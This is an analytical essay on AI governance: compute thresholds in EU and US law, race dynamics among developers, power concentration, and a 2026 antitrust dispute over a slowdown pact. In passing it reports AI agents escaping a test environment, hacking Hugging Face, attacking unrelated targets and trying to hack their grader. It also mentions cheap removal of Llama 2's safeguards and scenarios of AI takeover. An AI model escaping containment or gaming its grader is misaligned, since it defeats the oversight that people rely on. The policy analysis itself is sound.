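Using AI models in research does not necessarily help small teams catch up. If every laboratory can rent the same model, all their experiments become more efficient and the ratio between their budgets stays the same. Leaders that keep their best models for themselves gain more than anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could grow into a large difference in capabilities if progress began to sustain itself.

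AI systems that do research also run on chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A high σ would help a brilliant team with little hardware if the researchers were human, but a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers, so big budgets have an advantage whether σ is high or low.

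### Buying insight

Mathematics needs very little equipment, so it has long been among the clearest examples of progress that depends on ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the three were withdrawn because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

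In this field, a company can now produce many new ideas by spending money to train a model, running it on thousands of problems and keeping the successes. For developers who can do this, the insight-driven route becomes part of the capital-intensive one. A mathematician with paper and a good idea can still prove a theorem, but someone may already have solved the problem with a model.

Checking an idea can take much more compute in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can often verify a proof with little computation once someone has written it in a formal language, whereas the only convincing test of a new training method may be a large training run. If a model proposed 4,000 training methods and 9 percent were good, a developer would still have to find the 360 or so that work. Making ideas easier to generate could therefore make the compute for testing them more valuable. An idea of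 the kind Byrnes describes would be an exception, because a single chip would be enough to demonstrate it. A small team could then rent a public model, ask it for such ideas and test them at home.

Automated research may also make developers' discoveries more alike. Patel remarked on how similar different companies' models are, and Sutskever attributed this to their training on the same data. Similar models working on the same problems will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Usually, either several developers would then solve a given problem or none would, as with teams that all depend on one method. One developer would be more likely to make a discovery alone if it had a much better model or had thought of a question that nobody else was asking.

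### What would favour each view

The clearest evidence for the insight-driven route would be a laboratory beating the leaders' models on private tests with a hundredth of their compute and without distilling from those models. A small system that learned a wide range of skills from scratch, with far less data than language models need, would also support Byrnes. The lack of such a system today is only weak evidence against him, because he expects it to look unimpressive until near the end of its development. His view of language models is easier to test. He predicts that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one does, a central premise of his argument is wrong.

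The view that large computing budgets remain necessary would be stronger if researchers found more ideas that save little compute in small models but a great deal in large ones, particularly among the reasoning methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. It would also be stronger if SSI and similar companies needed frontier-sized budgets before producing any results.

Only AI developers have the data that would show whether compute can produce insight in AI research as it does in mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more researchers, human or artificial, and others more experimental compute. An easier method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If teams with many more AI researchers and the same experimental compute progressed much faster, labour would be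 replacing compute, and the developers who could run the most AI researchers would gain the most. If those teams barely sped up, experimental compute would be the limit, and a small team's best hope would be an idea it could test with little compute.

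## What governments can monitor on each route

An expensive AI project is hard to hide, but a government might not hear of a small team's project until it has succeeded. Many writers on AI policy therefore expect the capital-intensive route to be easier to govern, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have applied the same reasoning in their rules for the largest models.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

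Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons for regulating AI through its hardware:

- *Detection.* Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of linked chips, in a building that may cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.
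- *Exclusion.* Whoever holds a chip can cut other people off from it, and two users can't have the same capacity at once. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anybody can copy it for almost nothing.
- *Counting.* Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.
- *Few suppliers.* The chip supply chain runs through a handful of companies, so a government can watch or restrict the flow there.

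Governments can count a developer's chips to estimate the most computation it could have used for training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity for 90 days, passing 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. A company with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years. A regulator who knows of every cluster with at least 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent, can be fairly sure that nobody else has started and finished a 10^26 FLOP training run in the last nine months.

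Sastry and colleagues also rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgements rather than measurements.

| | Detection | Exclusion | Counting | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
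| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The last row is why they favor regulating how companies develop models as well as how people use them. Thieves can copy a finished model, and a single copy runs on so little hardware that inspectors would struggle to find it.

Governments can detect only so much, even for compute. A satellite image may show a data centre but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centres also do ordinary work. Governments would have to get that information from the owners, usually cloud companies, whose customers have a legitimate interest in privacy. An owner could also hide chips underground, though that would cost much more.

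Belfield also sees chips as a bargaining tool. Governments could let companies build large clusters only if they accept oversight, and export advanced chips only to countries that enforce it. He compares this with nuclear export controls, where each controlled product has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

### Training thresholds in law

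The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this class because of its capabilities. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which California later adopted.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
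|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
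| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Registration open, deadline 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Notify the federal government, share safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These state laws may not last. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override such laws for three years.

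California's revenue test fits the capital-intensive route better than the insight-driven one. The state requires a developer to publish a safety framework only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has more than $500 million in annual revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would not have to publish one, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

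The EU's threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more and more companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July 2026, the Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, although it requires the Commission to amend that figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

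The Commission's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above the threshold by mid-2025. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter in which several organisations and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and call for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. European regulators do not yet count compute themselves, though it may be easy to count in principle.

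### What weakens the thresholds

Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. This is a cautious assumption, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a factor of two to six a year. After five years, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^26/2^5, or about 3 × 10^24. The company with 1,000 H100s could then train such a model in 90 days instead of nearly eight years, without buying another chip. The model would also be below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

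Faster progress considerably shortens the useful life of a threshold. The middle row below uses a rate of about 3.5, which follows from Mertens and colleagues' study of language models.

| Assumed yearly gain from better methods | FLOP needed after five years | Time until a capability that needed 10^26 needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| Factor of 3.5 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.8 years |
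| Factor of 6 | 1 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |

Cheaper chips add to the effect. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has recently bought 49 percent more computation each year. If that continues, then even at the slowest rate in the table, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $430,000 in five years.

Regulators would therefore have to raise a threshold to keep the list of companies short, and lower it to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. Sastry and colleagues make a related distinction between absolute and relative capabilities. If the leaders' training compute grew fivefold a year for the same five years, their newest models would use 100,000 times as much as the 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. A high threshold would still identify the leaders, but it would do little about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone design a pathogen, once many people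 can afford to train one.

Some specialised models fall far below the thresholds. AlphaFold 2, for example, needed less than 10^23 FLOP. Biden's order accounted for such models by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences.

Developers can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs instead of when it is trained. European law counts all the computation used for training, and California's threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Neither definition clearly covers the computation a reasoning model does while it works on an answer. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that reasons for an hour could outperform one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that answers at once, yet only the second is above California's threshold.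 Inspectors can find the large data centres that a service with millions of users needs, but one person running one copy may need only a few dozen chips.

Open-weight models weaken control further because people who download one don't need to train it. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties under EU guidelines only if they use more than a third of the compute originally used to train it. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is roughly 10,000 times the compute $200 would have bought in 2025. The rule spares thousands of small businesses needless paperwork, but it also exempts people who make a model more dangerous with little compute.

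### The crowded-frontier argument

In early 2025, several leading developers had reportedly got disappointing results from their largest pre-training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asked what would happen to regulation if this stage of training stopped producing large gains. The argument is as follows:

1. Good training text is finite. One estimate puts the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were using around 15 trillion.
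2. If more pre-training no longer helps, the leaders stop pulling ahead and other companies catch up with them.
3. The leaders buy fewer chips for pre-training, so chips become cheaper and more newcomers can reach the same level.
4. Nobody can predict which new method will work, so investors back many small companies instead of one large one, and researchers leave to found their own.
5. Regulators then have to watch a crowd of developers who are trying different methods, and can no longer forecast a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

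The first step allows more growth than it may seem to. If developers enlarge models and data in equal proportion, using 20 times as much text requires 400 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, reaching that level would take almost four years.

Caputo thinks regulators have tacitly relied on having only a few companies to watch. The AI Act's definitions are vague enough that officials can in practice wait for OpenAI or Google to release something and then decide that the law covers it. That approach would not work with dozens of little-known developers. Export controls would also lose much of their effect if chips were no longer the scarce input.

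Events since then have not followed this path. Chips are still scarce, and the leaders keep buying more. Caputo had allowed for this, noting that companies could find new ways to turn compute into progress, such as longer reasoning, model-generated training data, and automated research. All three have since become important. But the fifth step depends only partly on crowding. Even with three leaders, a regulator who knows only the size of a pre-training run can now predict less about what the model will be able to do.

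If many companies are working at the frontier, Caputo suggests monitoring the sources of progress instead of every company, because there are probably fewer promising methods than developers using them. Regulators could also assess similar models as a group. China may be better prepared for this than Europe or the United States, because its government has kept a registry of algorithms since 2021 and is used to tracking large numbers of them.

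### Monitoring research and researchers

Thresholds don't help against an idea that works on little hardware, so some proposals would restrict the research itself. One is a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include methods for splitting a training run among many small sites.

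The cap on compute would weaken over time without the ban on research. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a fixed cap would allow 32 times as much effective compute after five years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a cap on compute. Barnett estimates that eight H100s were enough to develop about half of the training innovations he studied, and that is too few chips for any plausible registry to detect. A government can also try to stop publication, but the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. GCHQ kept its own version secret, but researchers at MIT still found the method. Sastry and colleagues add that such rules may hold back law-abiding domestic researchers while foreign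 ones carry on.

A partly effective ban could make a lone developer more likely. In the Poisson model of multiple discovery, if an average of five teams would find an idea, the chance that exactly one does is 3 percent. If a ban stops four fifths of them, the average falls to one. There is still a 63 percent chance that somebody finds the idea, and in 58 percent of those cases only one team does. That team would have ignored the ban or worked where it did not apply, and would have strong reason to keep its work secret. A ban that stopped 99 percent of the teams would cut the chance of any discovery to about 5 percent, so the case for restricting research depends heavily on how complete the ban would be.

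A separate objection to tracking ideas is that it threatens scientific freedom, because it means watching what people read, write and discuss, while tracking chips intrudes on a few large companies. Sastry and colleagues think civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control researchers. But Belfield points out that regulators already have to approve certain high-risk biological experiments in advance. A similar rule for machine learning would require much closer surveillance, because a researcher may need only a laptop and a rented chip, whereas those biological experiments usually need a specialised laboratory.

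Reporting duties are less intrusive. A law could require laboratories to tell a government about important results in confidence, without forbidding the work. Current laws mostly require reports only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August, and it sent developers its first formal questions on the 24th, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

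Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act can cover models that their developers never release. Regulators would still have to find out that such a model existed, and they might depend on an employee to tell them. California's law extends protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in August 2026.

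Whistleblowers are likely to be most useful for exposing projects with many employees, where governments need them least. If each employee who knew of a dangerous project had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 such employees would have a 98 percent chance of being exposed, while one with ten would have an 18 percent chance. Members of a small team may also be less willing to report it if they are friends who own much of the company. Protection for whistleblowers costs little and does not restrict research, so it seems worth having on either route, but governments can't expect it to replace the information they get from counting chips.

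### Few developers and governable developers

Having few developers does not guarantee that anyone can govern them. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power by the estimates given earlier, so an agreement on compute might need only those two governments to agree. But no court or regulator has authority over them, and either could withdraw. A single EU law, by contrast, covers twelve companies that all sell to Europeans. The Commission can demand access to their models, keep the models off the European market and fine the companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

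The fine alone may not deter a leading developer. A company with $45 billion in annual sales would pay at most $1.35 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 12 days in the third quarter of 2026. Losing access to the European market would probably cost far more. A company could also use its wealth to influence the officials who are supposed to regulate it, and a government that ran its own AI project would be regulating itself.

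Belfield's plan to trade chips for oversight could work on countries that must import chips, but the two countries that matter most would be the hardest to bind. The plan gives nobody much influence over the United States, which controls much of the supply, and any influence over China would shrink as Chinese companies learned to make better chips.

Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have signed an EU-backed initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the American government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would slow innovation. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it would take time.

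## How the number of developers affects safety work

International agreements take a long time to reach, so for now developers mostly decide for themselves how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how the number of rivals might affect that decision. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can get ahead by neglecting safety.

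### The race model

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

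The parameter µ is the largest possible difference in ability between teams, divided by what a team gains by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all saves three months and the teams' abilities differ by up to a year's work, µ is 4. If their abilities differ by up to three months' work, µ is 1, and a weak team can overtake almost any rival by taking risks.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e · s, because the rival's AI would also have worked with probability s. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

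s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If all teams' capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. With a lead of Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from the paper's formulas.

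| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | Five teams | µ = 4, e = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Less enmity (e) or a higher µ also reduces the risk. Extra teams do no harm in two situations. If no capabilities are known, the risk stays at zero as long as µ is at least e times the number of teams. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, that allows up to eight teams. If teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is weak only if every team is weak. Five teams are then safer than two once µ passes about 3.8 at e = 0.5, or 7.3 at e = 1, though the risk with two teams is by then only about 5 and 2.5 percent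 respectively.

### How well the model fits AI companies

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to the first row of the table, knowing their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Scaling laws and public tests have since moved the large language-model companies towards the last row, where extra teams always add risk. Their leads are also short. Early in 2026, four of them passed the same score within nine weeks. A small team working quietly on an unusual idea would be nearer the first two rows. For a given number of teams, the insight-driven route might therefore involve less reckless racing, but secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to trust one another or for anyone to check what they were doing.

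The assumption of a single winner fits less well. AI companies release one system after another, and several can stay in business. A company that loses one round can try again, so it has less reason to take risks, and the model is too pessimistic about a field with many developers in this respect. It is too optimistic in another, because it includes only the winner's precautions, while in practice the company that finishes second can also cause a disaster.

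Safety work slows a company down, but a reader of Armstrong and colleagues' paper objected that teams need some of it for their systems to work in the real world at all. For example, customers will not pay for an agent that ignores instructions. This incentive applies only to failures that customers notice, so a company may still be tempted to skip two months of tests for rarer ones.

Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and µ = 1 and e = 1. At equilibrium, each chooses s = 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both kept a promise of complete safety (s = 1), each could expect 0.5. But if only one kept it, the other would do best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff to 0.54. Each team therefore needs some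 way to check that the other is keeping the agreement, even though both gain from it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about a race between states. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They argue that winning would be worth much less than it seems, because a state close to superintelligence might provoke a pre-emptive attack, lose control of the system, or give whoever ran the project enough power to end democracy at home. If they are right, states need reassurance more than punishment. But they assume that the project would be too large to hide and that only well-resourced states could attempt it, so their argument is much weaker if a small team could do the same work.

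### Adopting a safety method everywhere

Even a very good safety method gives incomplete protection if one developer able to cause a catastrophe does not use it. Suppose each developer decides independently, and is 99 percent likely to use a method that is easy to adopt but only 80 percent likely to use one that is hard to adopt. The table shows the chance that all of them adopt each method.

| Developers able to cause the harm | Cheap method | Costly method |
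|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 51% |
| 12 | 89% | 7% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.1% |

The cheap safety method does better with 30 developers than the costly one does with three. Making a method cheaper may therefore achieve more than keeping the number of developers low. For harms that no single developer could make catastrophic, adoption by 11 of 12 companies would remove most of the danger.

The number of developers that matters for safety also includes every follower that has reached the dangerous capability, and followers may find precautions harder to afford. Testing that costs $1 million adds less than 0.1% to the cost of a $1.5 billion training run, but 20% to the cost of a $5 million one. When only a few developers are at the frontier, they have some months to develop a safety method and share it before the followers need it.

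Developers do not decide entirely independently, because a law can require all of them to act and because they copy one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this copying a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them, and that competition for staff adds pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei's strategy depends on this account being true. He also says the effect is stronger for the leading company, which gives even a cautious developer a reason to race for first place.

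### Whether methods carry over to a new kind of system

A method that every developer adopts may still fail if the systems change. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of those models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He finds current models far more informative and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

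How well safety work on today's systems carries over to dangerous ones depends on how similar they are. On the capital-intensive route they would probably be similar, since each model is usually a larger or longer-trained version of the last, but new problems still appear. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, according to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Tests on one chatbot at a time would be unlikely to have revealed this behavior.

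The methods might work much less well on the kind of brain-like system Byrnes expects. Developers can monitor a reasoning model partly by reading the steps it writes down, but they could not do this with a system that did not reason in words. Training on examples of good answers might also have less influence on a system that learned mainly from its own experience. Isolating a system, limiting its internet access and letting outsiders inspect the work would still be useful if the team knew how to do these things and had time.

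The technical route therefore matters separately from the number of developers. Three companies with a new kind of system could be in a worse position than twelve with familiar ones, because none of the three would have a tested safety method to adopt. A slowdown that covered only the large companies building language models could also give a different approach time to overtake them, and much of their safety work during the slowdown would then be on the wrong kind of system.

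### The case against having few developers

The race model and the adoption table both favour a small number of developers, and the extreme case is a single developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the American government merged the leading projects or shut down all but one. It concludes, with little confidence, that this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

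A single project would have no Western competitor, so fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Its leaders might find it easier, for instance, to make its AI systems secretly loyal to them. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, and withholding them would leave everyone else weaker. It would probably work more closely with the government, too. Forethought worries that a small group could use such a project to seize power permanently. Checks and balances might help, but nobody has explained convincingly what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

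Forethought expects the benefits of a single project to be smaller than they look. Racing among Western companies would end, although regulation might have reduced it anyway and teams inside the project could still compete. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. Security could improve or worsen. If thieves had a 10 percent chance of stealing a model from each of five independent projects, they would have a 41 percent chance of getting at least one. A single project could spend more on protection, but it would also attract more determined attacks, and one successful theft would expose everything.

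Readers raised several objections:

- Some thought several projects could never be as secure as one, because a thief needs only the weakest and more people would know the secrets.
- Another argued that a concentration of human power matters only if humans stay in control of the AI, so the conclusion depends on thinking a takeover by AI unlikely. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10 percent and admits that it has not modelled the trade-off.
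- Others expected a single project to be slow, and compared it to fusion research, where one favoured design took most of the money for decades. They disagreed about whether this held fusion back or whether better materials simply had to come first.
- Several worried about who would be in charge, since a government could appoint somebody who did not understand the dangers.

One reader made a more general argument against having many projects, comparing each new system to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous ones. More projects mean more chances of drawing one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a similar thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. If each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, they would rather have a large population of them, about a tenth of which would side with humanity, than rely on one. With ten independent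 systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is almost 100 percent. The choice depends on whether one hostile system can do irreparable damage before the others stop it. If all ten came from similar data and methods, they would tend to be aligned or misaligned together, so having ten would make little difference.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also describe when several systems would survive. The first system can eliminate the second if its attack takes less time than the lag between them plus the second's time to prepare a defence. If an attack takes about 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second system almost always survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, it almost never survives. Even with many developers, long lags between them could therefore leave one system in control. Kirk-Giannini and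 Goldstein add that prolonged conflict between surviving systems could also harm people.

Some options fall between a single project and an unregulated race. Forethought suggests a central project that does only pre-training and safety tests, and lets several companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Alternatively, the leader could be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This requirement would limit the leader's lead and preserve some outside checking, but increase the number of developers who must use each safety method.

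### The antitrust dispute of 2026

When there are only a few companies, they can more easily agree on precautions, but also on raising prices or holding back better products. American antitrust law restricts such agreements, and companies may be unsure whether working together on safety would count as collusion. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, August 2026) supported a bill to keep that uncertainty from deterring legitimate work on security.

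The question became urgent on 12 September, when Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. For the second, Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

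OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different view of the law. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company could start work without waiting for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision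 not to wait as evidence of intent. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors setting the pace privately, not to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Critics of the companies had a similar concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic even if its fears were sincere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. The article describes a request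 for broad immunity to pursue a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to use a defense bill to create an antitrust exemption for AI (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Companies may not need an exemption to work together on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have several legal ways to do so, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already allows such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance.

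The legal risk probably depends on the kind of cooperation. If companies share a test for dangerous behaviour, customers lose little, and the test may reach every developer sooner. If they agree to delay the release of better models, customers lose the earlier access they would otherwise have had. Yet the race model suggests that an agreement to delay could reduce safety risk the most. Merging teams, which Armstrong and colleagues considered the most helpful way to reduce their number, would raise its own antitrust problems.

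A government could avoid the problem by setting the limits itself, but President Trump rejected calls for regulation. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

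Even a lawful agreement among four American companies would leave out the developers just behind them. Fudan University summarises a report that favours a simultaneous, verified pause across several countries, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. The same applies to a small group of laboratories. Moonshot's best open-weight model was about two months behind the closed models when the company released its weights in November 2026. If the leaders stopped for the year or two that Amodei would like to gain, Moonshot could overtake them unless it also stopped or needed to learn from their new models to make progress.
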